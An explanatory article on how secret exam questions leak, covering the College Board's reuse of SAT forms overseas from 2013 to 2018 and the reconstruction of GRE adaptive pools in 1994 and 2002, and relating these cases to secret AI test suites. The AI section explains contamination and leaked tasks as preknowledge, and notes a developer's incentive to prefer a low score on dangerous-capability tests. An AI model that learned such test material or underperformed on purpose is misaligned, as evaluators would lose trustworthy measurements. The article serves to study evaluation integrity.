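# Leaked Questions in High-Stakes Exams and What They Teach About Secret AI Test Suites

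## What a secret test question is and how it stops being secret

Universities, licensing boards and governments use exams to decide who may study medicine, practise pharmacy or enter a profession. These exams are called high-stakes because their results have direct and important consequences for the people who take them. The organisations that run them keep the questions secret until the day of the test, and many keep them secret afterwards so they can reuse them. For decades, candidates, coaching schools and criminals have tried to get the questions early, and they have often succeeded. People who build tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems now keep questions secret too, because a score reveals little if the test taker already knew the answers.

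### Items, forms and pools

Test specialists call a scored question an item. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the professional body for test specialists in the United States, defines the term to include any exercise or task for which the test taker has to choose or produce a response. Each item comes with an answer key or, for essays and practical tasks, a set of marking rules. A form is a fixed set of items that makes up one version of a test. Computer-delivered exams often have no fixed forms. Instead, the software assembles each person's test from a stock of items called an item pool. In a computerized adaptive test, the computer picks each next item, or block of items, based on the answers so far, so people at neighbouring desks may see quite different questions.

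When candidates take different versions of an exam, those who get an easier version have an unfair advantage, as Kolen (1988) illustrates with two students in a teaching module. Testing bodies correct for this by equating, which means adjusting scores so that they are comparable across versions. If candidates of equal ability average 32 points on the old version and 30 on the new one, with the same spread, then 40 points on the new version count as 42 on the old.

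Making several versions of a test goes back to the First World War. The US Army built alternate forms of its Army Alpha intelligence test by assigning items to forms at random, partly to prevent cheating, according to Moses (2025) in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*.

### Why testing bodies use questions more than once

A usable item is expensive to produce. Someone writes it, others review it, and the testing body tries it out on real test takers to learn how hard it is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) breaks down these costs for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that measures what schoolchildren know. Writing and reviewing an item costs about $3,700 on average, and the tryout adds roughly $36,500. About half of the new items then fail, so NAEP develops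 some 600 a year to obtain 300. NAEP's costs are unusually high, and its tryout figures probably include a share of fixed costs. The report puts the whole process for ordinary items elsewhere in the industry at anywhere from a few hundred dollars to just under $3,000 each. At the top of that range, developing the items for a 100-item form costs close to $300,000.

NAEP spreads the expense by using each item about four times and replacing roughly 50 of an assessment's 200 items at each round. Replacing items or whole pools on a schedule is called rotation. *Was the SAT Leaked?* (Gewertz, 2018) reports that the College Board, which owns the SAT, the US college entrance exam, told the news agency Reuters that using each test only once could as much as double the fee. The College Board has an interest in that estimate, and Gewertz gives no breakdown. The pressure to reuse items is greater still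 for exams that candidates can take on demand, such as the GRE for graduate school and the TOEFL for English. Wang (2016) says those programmes repeat some items because constantly developing new ones is expensive.

Cost is only part of the explanation, because making scores comparable through equating normally requires reusing questions that some earlier candidates have seen. If the average score falls from one year to the next, the new form may be harder or the new candidates weaker, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. In an anchor design, both forms include a common block of questions, the anchor, and the testing body estimates each group's ability from its results on that block. The SAT adopted this method in 1941. A random-groups design has no anchor. The testing body alternates an old form and a new one among candidates in the same sitting, so the two groups are about equally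 able and any gap in their scores reflects a difference between the forms. The ACT, the SAT's main rival, equates this way, as did the SAT after its 2016 redesign. This design reuses a whole old form, and Moses notes that it suits programmes that can do so without security problems.

### Exposure, compromise and preknowledge

Showing an item to test takers is called exposure, and an item's exposure rate is the share of test takers who see it. If a computer draws 30 items at random from a pool of 300 for each test taker, each item has an exposure rate of 10 per cent. Any two test takers then share 3 of their 30 items on average. This shared proportion, here also 10 per cent, is called the test overlap.

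An item that has been shown to candidates may still be secret. It is compromised when its content has reached people who may later be tested on it, and the number of exposures is a poor guide to whether that has happened. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, writing from the test-centre company Pearson VUE, points out that a programme could show an item to hundreds of thousands of candidates without compromising it, while showing it once to the wrong candidate can be enough. He suspects that researchers study exposure so much partly because it is the easier problem. A testing body can count exposures from its own records, whereas compromise happens in chat groups and coaching schools.

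Zara's definition of a compromised item is stricter than the everyday sense of a leak. It requires that the item's statistics have changed, usually because it has become easier, and that there is reason to believe its content has spread or too many people have seen it. Both conditions matter because an item's statistics can change without a leak. A question about HIV was much harder in 1983 than in 2006 because the public had learned more. This change over time in an item's difficulty for people of the same ability is called item drift.

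Preknowledge is what a test taker knows of an item before being tested on it. LSAC's *Test Security*, a page from the Law School Admission Council, which runs the US law school entrance test, treats an item as compromised whenever a test taker has preknowledge of it. A leaked item doesn't always give anyone preknowledge, since it may sit on a website that no later candidate opens. A candidate who does study it may memorise a wrong answer. Zara adds that a compromised item may make no material difference to anyone's score, and he recommends a different response in that case.

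### How questions get out

Searching candidates at the door cannot stop them from memorising questions, and some sit an exam for that purpose. Test specialists use the term "item harvesting" for the organised collection of live questions by memorising, photographing or stealing them. Zara warns that richer and more realistic question formats are easier to remember and pass on. He mentions one national exam whose administrators were gathering evidence that candidates treated their first attempt as a study session and only tried in earnest on later ones.

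When students in different time zones sit the same exam at different times, those who finish first can share the questions from memory before others start. The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma worldwide, found students posting what they recalled in this way in May 2024. IB's *Update on May DP exams* (2024) describes the number of students involved as very small. Tes (2024) reported that the IB nevertheless changed its rules for the November session. It moved start times at certain schools and required at least two hours of supervision even for a one-hour exam, which keeps early finishers away from their phones for longer.

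Insiders can do more damage because they can reach the whole paper before anyone has sat it. Police in Malaysia arrested three teachers over leaked papers for the 2026 SPM, the national school-leaving exam, according to The Straits Times' *3 teachers arrested over Malaysia’s national exam paper leak* (2026). The main suspect was an area supervisor who had managed the vault for 14 years and knew the safe's combinations. The Independent Singapore's *SPM exam leak forces 420,828 Malaysian students to retake 6 subjects* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, security cameras recorded him photographing the papers in the strongroom. Social media users claimed that sellers were asking 500 ringgit, about 154 Singapore dollars, per subject.

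India's medical entrance test, the NEET, has leaked at two different stages. In 2024 the paper leaked after it had left the testing agency, during printing, transport or storage. The agency then set up a sealed room for paper-setting with no phones or internet, logged every opening of a file and required staff to shred their notes. Officials now believe that the 2026 leak began during paper-setting. The Indian Express' *NEET was supposed to be leak-proof in 2026* (2026) reports that the 13 people arrested included translators and subject experts, and several of its sources blamed lax enforcement of the protocol rather than its design. Telegraph India's *Leaked, cancelled, reconducted* (2026) reports that a "guess paper" that overlapped with the real one had circulated for more than a month. The authorities cancelled the 3 May exam and held it again on 21 June.

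Teachers can also leak questions. NCME's *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012) lists previewing a test, drilling pupils on live items and photocopying booklets. It advises testing everyone in a narrow window, with the main subjects on the same day and at the same time. An exam that everyone takes at once needs to stay secret only until it starts, and a leak tends to cause a public scandal and a resit. An on-demand exam cannot use this defence, so its items have to stay secret for as long as they remain in the pool, and a leak may go unnoticed while the testing body keeps using them.

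### What a leak does to a question's statistics

Testing bodies describe how hard an item is with item response theory, a statistical model of the chance that a person of given ability answers a given item correctly. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a version in 1960 in which items differ only in difficulty. The widely used two-parameter logistic curve adds a second property:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

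Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

On a hard item with a = 1 and b = 1.5, an average candidate (θ = 0) has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18 per cent, of answering correctly, and a strong candidate (θ = 1.5) has a 50 per cent chance. If 30 per cent of candidates at every level have seen the item and always get it right, the share of correct answers rises to 0.7 × 18 + 30, or about 43 per cent, among average candidates and to 65 per cent among strong ones. A curve through those two new points has a difficulty of about 0.5 and a discrimination of about 0.6. The wording hasn't changed, but the item now appears to be of medium difficulty,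 and it separates strong candidates from weak ones less well because the leak helped the weaker group more.

A smaller leak is much harder to see. If only 5 per cent of candidates have preknowledge, the share of correct answers among average candidates rises from 18 to 22 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of 200. One way round this is to look at people instead of items. *Detecting Item Preknowledge Using a Predictive Checking Method* (Wang, Liu and Hambleton, 2017) estimates a person's ability from items that almost nobody has seen, then checks whether the same person does suspiciously well on the repeated ones.

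A candidate who saw the question in advance gets a higher score than they deserve, because the scoring still treats the item as hard. If the leaked items belong to an anchor, the error spreads to everyone. When two groups are equally able but the later one has seen part of the anchor, its high anchor scores make it look more able, yet it does no better on the rest of its form. Equating then overestimates the new form's difficulty and raises the scores of everyone who took it, including those who never saw a leaked question.

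### Secret test suites for AI systems

A secret AI test suite is a set of tasks for measuring AI systems whose content its owners withhold from developers and the public. Developers can use the scores to tell whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor or was merely exposed to the test before. Independent evaluators can use them to compare competing companies' systems without relying on the companies' own figures. Regulators may want such a suite if a score is to trigger a legal duty or delay a release, which would make the test high-stakes. Unlike most exam candidates, a company may prefer a low score when the test measures its model's dangerous abilities.

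Most of the exam vocabulary carries over directly.

| Exam | AI test suite |
|---|---|
| Item | A task, such as a mathematics problem or a software fault to repair |
| Answer key or marker | A grader: a stored answer, a program that checks the output, or another AI model that marks it |
| Test taker | A model |
| Form | A fixed set of tasks that evaluators run together |
| Exposure | A run in which a model receives the task |
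| Preknowledge | What a model has learned of a task in advance, often through contamination, the presence of test content in its training data |

Exams and AI test suites differ in some ways. A national exam may have hundreds of thousands of candidates, whereas a suite may test a few dozen models, too few to estimate a response curve for each task precisely. A human candidate remembers only fragments of the exam, but when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer could store the full text of every task, so a single run can amount to Zara's one showing to the wrong candidate. Every copy of a model also shares what that model has learned. However, evaluators can run an old model on new tasks for as long as the model remains available, so they can compare generations without keeping an anchor secret for years. Exam bodies cannot do this because they cannot call back the candidates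 of ten years ago to sit this year's form.

Exam bodies and the owners of AI test suites therefore both need to know how long secret questions stay secret once testing begins, how often to replace them, and how to detect a leak that nobody has reported.

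## The SAT: paper forms reused abroad, 2013 to 2018

For years the College Board gave new SAT forms to candidates in the United States and reused all or large parts of them overseas some months later. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran the sittings and handled security. The SAT has since moved to computers and a large item pool, but between 2013 and 2018 it was still mainly a paper exam. During those years, coaching companies in China and South Korea built a business on collecting old forms.

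Most of what outsiders know about the reused SAT forms comes from a March 2016 Reuters investigation based on internal College Board documents and interviews with students, tutors and officials. Coconuts' *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before* reproduces the first part, and NDTV republished the second.

### Booklets of old answers

Cram schools compiled past questions into booklets that Chinese students call jijing. The booklets contained key words from the correct answers, so a student who recognised a reading passage could pick the right option without working through the text. One student who took the SAT in Hong Kong in December 2013 told Reuters that his booklet had given him the answers to about half of the critical reading section, and he scored 800, the maximum. Sanli, the Shanghai company behind the booklet, enrolled about 8,000 test-preparation students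 a year, and a manager there confirmed that it compiled such material.

Some cram schools had contacts in the United States who sat the exam and memorised the questions or secretly photographed the pages. Others got questions from internet forums where American teenagers discussed each sitting and sometimes tried to reconstruct the whole test within hours. The College Board sent 18 take-down notices to websites in the year before the investigation, but it had little power over sellers in China, where Reuters found at least 11 vendors offering old SATs on the shopping site Taobao.

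Even a partial leak could help a student, since one additional correct answer could raise a section score by 10 or 20 points. A student who took the exam in Hong Kong in November 2014 recognised five questions from paraphrases in her booklet and said that answering them quickly left her more time for the reading passages. Accounts from students who benefited show that the booklets could work, but not how often they did. Stacy Caldwell, the College Board vice president in charge of the SAT, told Reuters that she didn't think the organisation had specific statistics on how many candidates had seen live material in advance.

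### South Korea in 2013 and the count of compromised forms

In May 2013 South Korean law enforcement discovered that local cram schools had obtained the form intended for that month's sitting. The College Board cancelled the exam nationwide, which it had never done for security reasons since the SAT began in 1926. It did not explain how the schools got the form.

College Board officials then reviewed the rest of their stock. In a confidential presentation dated June 2013, they counted 18 SAT forms worldwide and marked nine as having "some level of known compromise". They attributed four of the nine to a single Chinese website. Five of the nine were scheduled for use outside the United States in the coming school year. Leaks were more common among the shorter subject tests. Eight of 10 advanced mathematics forms and 10 of 13 biology forms had leaked in whole or in part, including three that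 nobody had ever taken. The count of nine SAT forms includes partial leaks, so it overstates the share of questions that had leaked, but it also omits any leaks the College Board didn't know about.

The officials considered keeping the full schedule in every country, and listed the "appearance that security situation is under control" among the benefits. Caldwell later called that passage badly worded. The officials rejected this option and cut the number of test dates from six a year to four in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but left the schedule unchanged in mainland China and Hong Kong, where far more students took the exam. Using the presentation's estimate of how many candidates would switch to the ACT if the SAT had fewer dates, Reuters calculated that the same cut in China would have cost the College Board $1.2 million to $1.5 million in a year. That was less than 0.2 per cent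 of its $841 million revenue, so lost fees alone are a weak explanation for the decision.

The College Board also confirmed that it went on using parts of at least some of the nine compromised forms. It said it gave them only in countries where it had not found the items in circulation. This precaution could work only if leaks stayed within borders, and the presentation acknowledged a "mobility risk" because Asian students often travelled abroad to take the SAT. Websites also carried the material across borders.

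### Eight further leaks and a series of warnings

Reuters identified eight occasions from late 2013 on when test material circulated online before an overseas sitting, in addition to the incidents the College Board had announced. Reports by Reuters and other news outlets give dates for several reused forms.

During a break in the January 2014 SAT, a student in Shanghai found other candidates in the corridor sharing answers and celebrating. The exam included reading sections from the December 2012 SAT, which a local cram school had used for practice. Nine pupils at one international school admitted having seen the entire test, and their principal said ETS cancelled their scores. The head of the cram school said he did not know that the practice paper contained questions from an upcoming exam. If so, his students gained their advantage without anyone identifying the next form in advance.

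A few days before the October 2014 sitting, a tutor in South Korea sent the College Board what he believed was a full copy of the exam. The sitting went ahead, and the College Board then withheld the scores of every candidate in China and South Korea while it investigated. The tutor sent ETS another warning before the sitting of 24 January 2015. The Japan Times' *Asian students cram for SATs with bootleg tests* (2015) reported that candidates in Hong Kong and Singapore that month received the form that the College Board had given in Asia the previous June, after copies had circulated freely online.

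In September 2015 a different informant, based in China, warned ETS that the form given in the United States in March was circulating in Asia. He sent extracts, then screenshots and photographs of what he believed was the booklet. On 18 September a Chinese test-preparation website posted several reading passages from the form. On 3 October the College Board gave the form in China and elsewhere.

The shortest interval came that winter. After the December 2015 sitting in the United States, someone posted a link on Reddit to a 21-page file of remembered questions. On 20 January 2016 the Chinese informant sent Reuters 47 photographs of the December booklet and predicted that the College Board would use it again three days later. The College Board did reuse parts of it. On 21 January it cancelled the sitting in mainland China and Macau, which affected 45 test centres, according to VOA. The sitting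 went ahead elsewhere in Asia, and the College Board later delayed some scores from Singapore and other cities.

Old SAT material also reappeared in the United States. Students who took the test there in January 2016 recognised several reading passages from June 2014, including one on dark matter.

### The College Board's reply to Reuters

Caldwell and her colleague Cynthia Schmeiser defended these decisions in a letter to Reuters dated 29 February 2016 (College Board, 2016). They wrote that if officials learned of a suspected leak early enough before a sitting, they replaced the form in the affected areas. If officials learned of it late but believed that few people had the material, they held the exam and used statistical analysis afterwards to look for cheating. If the leak had spread widely, they cancelled the sitting.

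This procedure depends on judging how far a leak has spread, which proved difficult in October 2015. Caldwell and Schmeiser wrote that the College Board had no evidence that anyone had stolen a form or knew which form it was about to use. They considered the informant's message too vague to be credible and suspected him of fishing for information. But the emails that Reuters reviewed contained screenshots and photographs, and the passages were online two weeks before the exam. The College Board was also wrong to ask whether anyone knew which form was coming, because it had already used this one, and candidates who study every old form in circulation don't need to know.

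Their explanation for leaving China out of the 2013 restrictions is also incomplete. They wrote that they had no evidence of anyone stealing materials there, which may be true of booklets stolen from test centres, but the presentation named a Chinese website as the source of four compromised forms.

Ray Nicosia, the head of test security at ETS, told Reuters that far less than 1 per cent of SAT candidates cheat. That figure is hard to reconcile with Caldwell's admission that the College Board couldn't count the people with preknowledge. The figure may be right if it covers only deliberate misconduct, since Caldwell blamed the cram schools and not the students who used their booklets. But a score inflated by preknowledge misleads a university whether or not the student meant to cheat.

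The College Board made its argument about cost in interviews with Reuters, not in the letter. It said that using each form only once could double the test fee, and a spokesman said the fee could more than double. The fee was up to $54.50, plus a $53 surcharge in East Asia. People familiar with the process said that a single form cost about $1 million and took up to 30 months to develop.

The claim looks doubtful if all candidates share the cost. VOA reported that nearly 1.7 million students in the American class of 2016 had taken the SAT at least once. An extra $54.50 from each would raise about $93 million, enough for some 90 new forms at $1 million each. The whole inventory in 2013 was 18 forms. The claim is more plausible if overseas candidates have to pay for their own forms. About 64,000 students took the SAT in East Asia in 2013–14, and six new forms a year would have cost about $94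 for each of them, nearly doubling what they already paid. Including candidates elsewhere overseas would lower that figure. The College Board didn't publish its calculation, so outsiders can't tell which group it expected to pay.

Time was a more serious constraint. To have a fresh form ready for October 2015, the College Board would have had to start work between spring 2013 and spring 2014, when its staff were also building a redesigned SAT. According to the letter, officials made sure in December 2013 that they had enough forms to last until the old test ended in January 2016, partly by taking back forms set aside for the PSAT, a preliminary version of the exam, and by assembling one more from unused items. When the January 2016 leak came to light, the College Board cancelled the test at those centres because it couldn't get them a different form in time.

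Reuters also gave score comparability as a reason for reuse. A form already given in the United States comes with a tested table for converting the number of correct answers into a scaled score, and the College Board can apply that table overseas without equating again. But the table is valid only for candidates who haven't seen the questions. If a booklet of leaked questions raises a candidate from 40 correct answers to 46, the candidate gets the scaled score for 46. Equating does require some old material, but the College Board could get it by including a set of anchor questions or by alternating one old form with a new one in an American sitting. Neal Kingston, a testing specialist who had worked at ETS for 12 years, told Reuters that using each form only once was the best practice for valid scores, though he acknowledged the expense and wanted the College Board to find a balance.

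### What disclosure laws did to the supply of forms

The College Board was already using some forms only once because of New York's 1979 "truth-in-testing" law, which required testing bodies to file the questions and answers with the state after a sitting and let candidates obtain copies. Supporters argued that candidates could then challenge faulty questions and learn from their mistakes. According to Education Week (1991), the law prompted the College Board and the ACT programme to adopt disclosure policies nationwide.

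A disclosed form can't be used again, and *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reported that the College Board put the cost of replacing one at more than $300,000. The College Board offered the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere, and blamed the state's disclosure law for the difference. In April 1990 it and other testing bodies sued to challenge the law, relying on an earlier ruling that mandatory disclosure of the medical school entrance test conflicted with copyright law. A consumer group replied that the testing companies had cut the dates to punish the state. Under an agreement in May 1990, the College Board added two New York sittings whose forms it could keep secret.

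The dispute returned to court in 1995, when Judge Neal McCurn granted the testing bodies a preliminary injunction in *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* after finding that their copyright claim was likely to succeed. The compromise law that followed, published by the New York State Senate as *Disclosure of test contents*, required the College Board to disclose four SAT forms a year from the 1996–97 test year, or every form if there were fewer than four regular sittings. From 2019–20, it required three forms for a year with four to six sittings and four for a year with seven or more. These rules covered only the regular Saturday paper sittings in New York, not make-up sessions or overseas exams.

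The law therefore removed up to four forms a year from the reusable stock and left the others secret. With seven American sittings a year, that would leave the main forms from only three sittings for reuse on six overseas dates. Separate make-up forms would add to the supply, but disclosure still made reusable forms scarcer and gave the College Board a reason to use the remaining ones more than once. It didn't force the College Board to send old forms abroad, and the Board was already paying for several single-use forms a year, which weakens its argument that single use was unrealistic.

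ACT's *Supporting Transparency and Modernizing Compliance in Testing* (2018) said the company would not offer every test date in New York and California because their laws would require it to release one more form a year, which it called "cost-prohibitive".

### The redesigned SAT and the leak of unused items

The College Board introduced a redesigned SAT in the United States on 5 March 2016, and the new format made the old jijing obsolete. To keep out people collecting questions to pass on, the College Board barred anyone who wasn't applying to college or for scholarships. Registrants who met its criteria for a security risk had to wait for the 7 May sitting. The College Board already planned to disclose that form, so collecting its questions would have had no lasting value.

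The protection failed on the first day. Sanli sent 11 teachers to the United States, where they questioned 40 Sanli students as they left the test centres. American candidates discussed the reading passages online within hours. By the end of the month, Reuters had seen two documents containing entire sections of the March exam, and three students confirmed that the material was genuine. In December New Oriental, China's largest private education company, posted a passage three days after it appeared in an American sitting, according to *Chinese co helps students game SAT*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo.

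Unlike the other leaks, the one that came to light in August 2016 involved items that no candidate had seen. Someone with access to material for future exams gave Reuters 21 reading passages, each with about a dozen questions, and about 160 mathematics problems, roughly 400 items in all. The passages were enough for the reading sections of four forms of the new SAT, since a form could contain five. *'Massive' breach exposes hundreds of questions for upcoming SAT exams* (Goddijn, 2016) reproduced the Reuters story. Reuters had no evidence that the items had reached cram schools, but the College Board still took the affected forms off its schedule.

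This leak did not involve reuse, so using each form only once would not have prevented it. The College Board had recently taken over management of the item bank from ETS. Consultants warned it in October 2013 that it had no plan to protect the new test material, and in June 2014 a staff member complained that too many people had access. The College Board said it had made significant progress on all the consultants' recommendations. *Former College Board SAT Designer Drawn Into FBI Probe* (Gewertz, 2016) reports that a former official said the FBI searched his home in August 2016, but the search does not establish who supplied the items.

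### The 2017 measures and the August 2018 sitting

David Coleman, the College Board's president, promised in September 2016 to scale back reuse. But in January 2017, students in Asia received parts of the form that American students had taken the previous June. Scans of that form had been widely available in China, and sellers in South Korea had offered it to students. The College Board cancelled an undisclosed number of scores.

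THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017) describes the security measures the College Board announced the following month. The College Board cut overseas test dates from six a year to four and cancelled the international sitting planned for June. It promised more audits of test centres, made anonymous reporting easier and said it would give law enforcement the names of people it suspected of harvesting questions. Anyone it caught gaining or sharing an unfair advantage could be banned from all its tests.

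With fewer test dates, the College Board needed fewer forms overseas. It also told VOA that it was developing more forms and "reducing re-use", but it did not promise to stop reusing them. The campaign group FairTest, a long-standing critic of standardised tests, compared the new rules to a barn door left wide open.

Within hours of the SAT on 25 August 2018, American candidates complained that it was the same exam the College Board had given in Asia the previous October. *Taking the SAT is hard enough* (Los Angeles Times) quoted a student who had found the same questions and an answer key online after his exam. Gewertz reported that the material had apparently circulated for many weeks beforehand, and that all 20 of one tutor's clients recognised an old Asian form as the test they had just taken. The College Board neither confirmed nor denied reusing the form. It held back some scores for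 analysis, and the father of a candidate in Florida sued. According to a university admissions official in Greenwich Free Press (2018), the College Board usually reused forms in the opposite direction, from the United States to other countries.

### From first use to leak and reuse

The table lists every case above for which the reports give dates or a clear order of events. In most cases of reuse, only part of the form is known to have reappeared.

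| First use | Earliest reported leak | Reuse or planned use | Time between uses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reported | Before the sitting | South Korea, May 2013, cancelled | Unknown | NDTV |
| December 2012 | Before reuse, date unknown | China, January 2014 | 13 months | NDTV |
| Asia, June 2014 | Between the two sittings | Hong Kong and Singapore, January 2015 | 7 months | The Japan Times |
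| June 2014 | Online discussion, date unknown | United States, January 2016 | 19 months | Coconuts |
| United States, March 2015 | By September 2015 | China and elsewhere, October 2015 | 7 months | NDTV |
| United States, December 2015 | Soon after the sitting | East Asia, January 2016, cancelled at 45 centres | Under 2 months | NDTV, VOA |
| Never used | By August 2016 | Future forms, withdrawn | None | Goddijn |
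| United States, June 2016 | Before reuse, date unknown | Asia, January 2017 | 7 months | THE Journal |
| Asia, October 2017 | Weeks before reuse | United States, August 2018 (alleged) | 10 months | Gewertz |

The median interval across the seven reuses is seven months. These are only the reuses that students or informants noticed, so the College Board's usual interval may have been different. The leaks whose timing is known took much less time, hours in March 2016 and three days in December 2016. Reusing a form after two months instead of seven would therefore have made little difference. A longer wait wouldn't have helped much either, because cram schools kept their archives and students still recognised passages after 19 months.

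A larger stock of forms would have made those archives less useful. With 9 of 18 forms compromised, a candidate who had studied all nine would have had a 50 per cent chance of being given one of them if the College Board chose forms at random. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would have required 180 forms, even if none of the new ones leaked. The additional 162 forms would have cost about $1 million each.

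## The GRE: an adaptive exam reconstructed from memory, 1994 and 2002

The College Board could at least keep a paper SAT form in storage between sittings. ETS gave up that interval for the GRE, the admission test for American graduate schools, when it began offering the exam as a computerized adaptive test in November 1993. Candidates had previously chosen among five sittings a year. *Graduate School Entry Test Joins Computer Era*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported at the launch that they could now book a seat on almost any day. Some candidates therefore saw live questions earlier in the same week that others took the exam.

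In *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (1995), the ETS researchers Stocking and Lewis pointed out that a testing body controls the exposure of paper tests in advance, by deciding how often to reuse a form and how soon a candidate may retake the exam. Those decisions offer little protection when a computer draws questions from the same pool every day. ETS expected the adaptive software to protect the questions instead, because in theory no two people would get the same exam and a memorised list would be of little use.

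### Two pools in fourteen months

The theory called for a large pool of questions, or several pools. The fullest account of what ETS used comes from Motz (1997), the federal judge in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. ETS ran the exam on one pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and replaced it with another at the beginning of October. About 420,000 people took the GRE in 1994, 100,000 of them by computer, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994). Tens of thousands of candidates therefore probably got questions from the earlier pool.

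At a New York State Senate committee hearing in May 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan and others asked whether candidates could pass questions on to people who had not yet taken the exam. ETS replied that it had "chosen to use many pools of questions simultaneously". Motz called this assurance "ill-founded", and FairTest, which also testified, called it untrue.

FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* quotes internal ETS documents from the court file. A year before the launch, two test developers wrote that they feared candidates would remember questions and reveal them to friends or a coaching school. Another designer had warned that no amount of exposure control could stop an organised group from memorising and sharing the items. FairTest was campaigning against computerised exams and chose which passages to quote, but Motz also noted that some people within ETS were concerned about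 security when the exam came on the market.

### Eighteen people and 200 questions

Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, sent three colleagues to take the adaptive exam in August 1994 and then took it himself. He said he wanted to learn about the format. They saw questions from the pool that ETS was about to withdraw. Three more employees took the exam between 28 October and 15 November, when it used the new pool. Ferreira found a high overlap among the questions they remembered, although they had taken the exam on different days. His superiors had him send 15 more people to test centres around the country in late November and early December to find out whether the problem was national.

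Kaplan had 22 people take the exam, and Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 live questions. Only the 18 who took it from late October onwards could have contributed, because the other four had seen the older pool. Over roughly six weeks, those 18 recovered an average of about 11 different questions each. When the list reached ETS on 10 December, the new pool had been in use for only ten weeks.

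Kaplan claimed to have 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If so, the pool held fewer than 300. The court opinion confirms the length of the list but not the percentage, and Motz thought Kaplan had arguably overstated the problem. Ferreira told reporters there had been "no organized plan" and that a normal student could have done the same. That was hard to reconcile with more than a dozen employees taking the exam across the country. Motz wrote that a court might conclude that Kaplan wanted to derail the adaptive GRE until the company had a better course to sell for it.

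ETS's president, Nancy Cole, allegedly told Kaplan at first that the questions it had collected were old. Kaplan then sent two more employees, who found the same questions still in use. In December 1994 Cole said there was no evidence of compromised results, but ETS only began studying how to detect suspicious answer patterns after Kaplan came forward. In a deposition that FairTest quotes, she later conceded that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers could have given a substantial advantage" to a later candidate. She was concerned that so few people had recovered so many questions, and that their tests had overlapped so much.

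The adaptive design helps explain the overlap. Everyone started with a question of medium difficulty, and the software then gave people of similar ability similar questions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* describes Kaplan's employees as expert test takers, so they probably saw many of the same hard questions. An average candidate would have seen fewer of them. But an average candidate who had studied the employees' list could have answered the early questions correctly, and the software would then have moved on to the hard questions that the list covered best. Hard questions also earned more credit.

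### The suspension and the lawsuit

On 15 December 1994 ETS announced that it would suspend the adaptive GRE for the last week of the month. Testing resumed in January for three weeks, and from February to August ETS offered the exam for only two or three weeks a month. It also began rotating question pools in January and sped up the development of new ones. With the shorter schedule, fewer people saw each question, but the exam lost the year-round convenience that ETS had promoted.

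The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS had delayed the move to a computer-only GRE by two years. ETS said the delay would give students more flexibility, while Kaplan attributed it to its own research. An ETS spokesman promised more question pools and hundreds of additional questions, but insisted that there had been "no chance" of anyone cheating by memorising questions.

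ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unauthorised access to stored electronic communications. In June 1997 Motz dismissed every claim except copyright, which he sent to trial. He doubted that the confidentiality statement bound candidates, because they first saw it on the day of the test, when they could no longer get a refund. He also identified a factual dispute over how long ETS could have kept using the October pool if Kaplan had not copied it. That question never went to trial, because in January 1998 Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

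Meanwhile ETS needed many more questions. Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1997), in *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, considered whether ETS could get some of them by regularly reusing questions it had already published. By then New York had extended some of its disclosure rules to adaptive exams, so publication was becoming harder to avoid.

### Scores that rose as the pool aged

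By 1999 ETS offered the GRE only on computer, and candidates could take it six days a week. Mayfield (2002), in *A D-Minus for Computer Exams*, estimated that ETS used each pool of questions for two or three months, down from eleven months for the original pool. ETS refused to say how long it used its questions.

Questions leaked in China, South Korea and Taiwan even when a pool was used for only two or three months. Candidates there posted the questions they remembered, and sometimes the answers, on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. The sites in China appeared to be non-profit and run by students. About 55,000 people a year took the GRE in the affected places, or roughly 9,000 to 14,000 during the life of one pool. If one in a hundred posted what they remembered, the sites would have had at least 90 contributors per pool, five times as many as Kaplan had needed.

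According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS*, the board that sets GRE policy recommended an investigation partly because graduate school deans had complained that some applicants' English fell well short of their verbal scores. In 2001 ETS began comparing changes in scores across 40 countries. It found a significant rise only on the verbal section, and only in China (including Hong Kong), South Korea and Taiwan.

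*ETS Says GRE Scores From China, South Korea, and Taiwan Are Suspect* (Wheeler, 2002), a report for the Chronicle of Higher Education, gives the most precise figures. Towards the end of a pool's life, average verbal scores rose by up to 100 points in China and up to 50 in South Korea and Taiwan, on a 200-to-800 scale. For the average to rise as much as it did in China, many candidates must have seen questions in advance. If half the Chinese candidates had used the websites, they would have had to gain 200 points each on average. Even if every user had gone from 200 to 800, a sixth of all candidates would have had to be users.

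In Mayfield's article, scores instead rose each time ETS introduced a new pool. Wheeler's account fits the mechanism better, because a new pool starts with no questions online and the posted list grows while the pool is in use. The timing Wheeler describes also helps rule out innocent explanations, since better teaching or stronger applicants could raise a country's average but wouldn't make it climb as a pool grew older.

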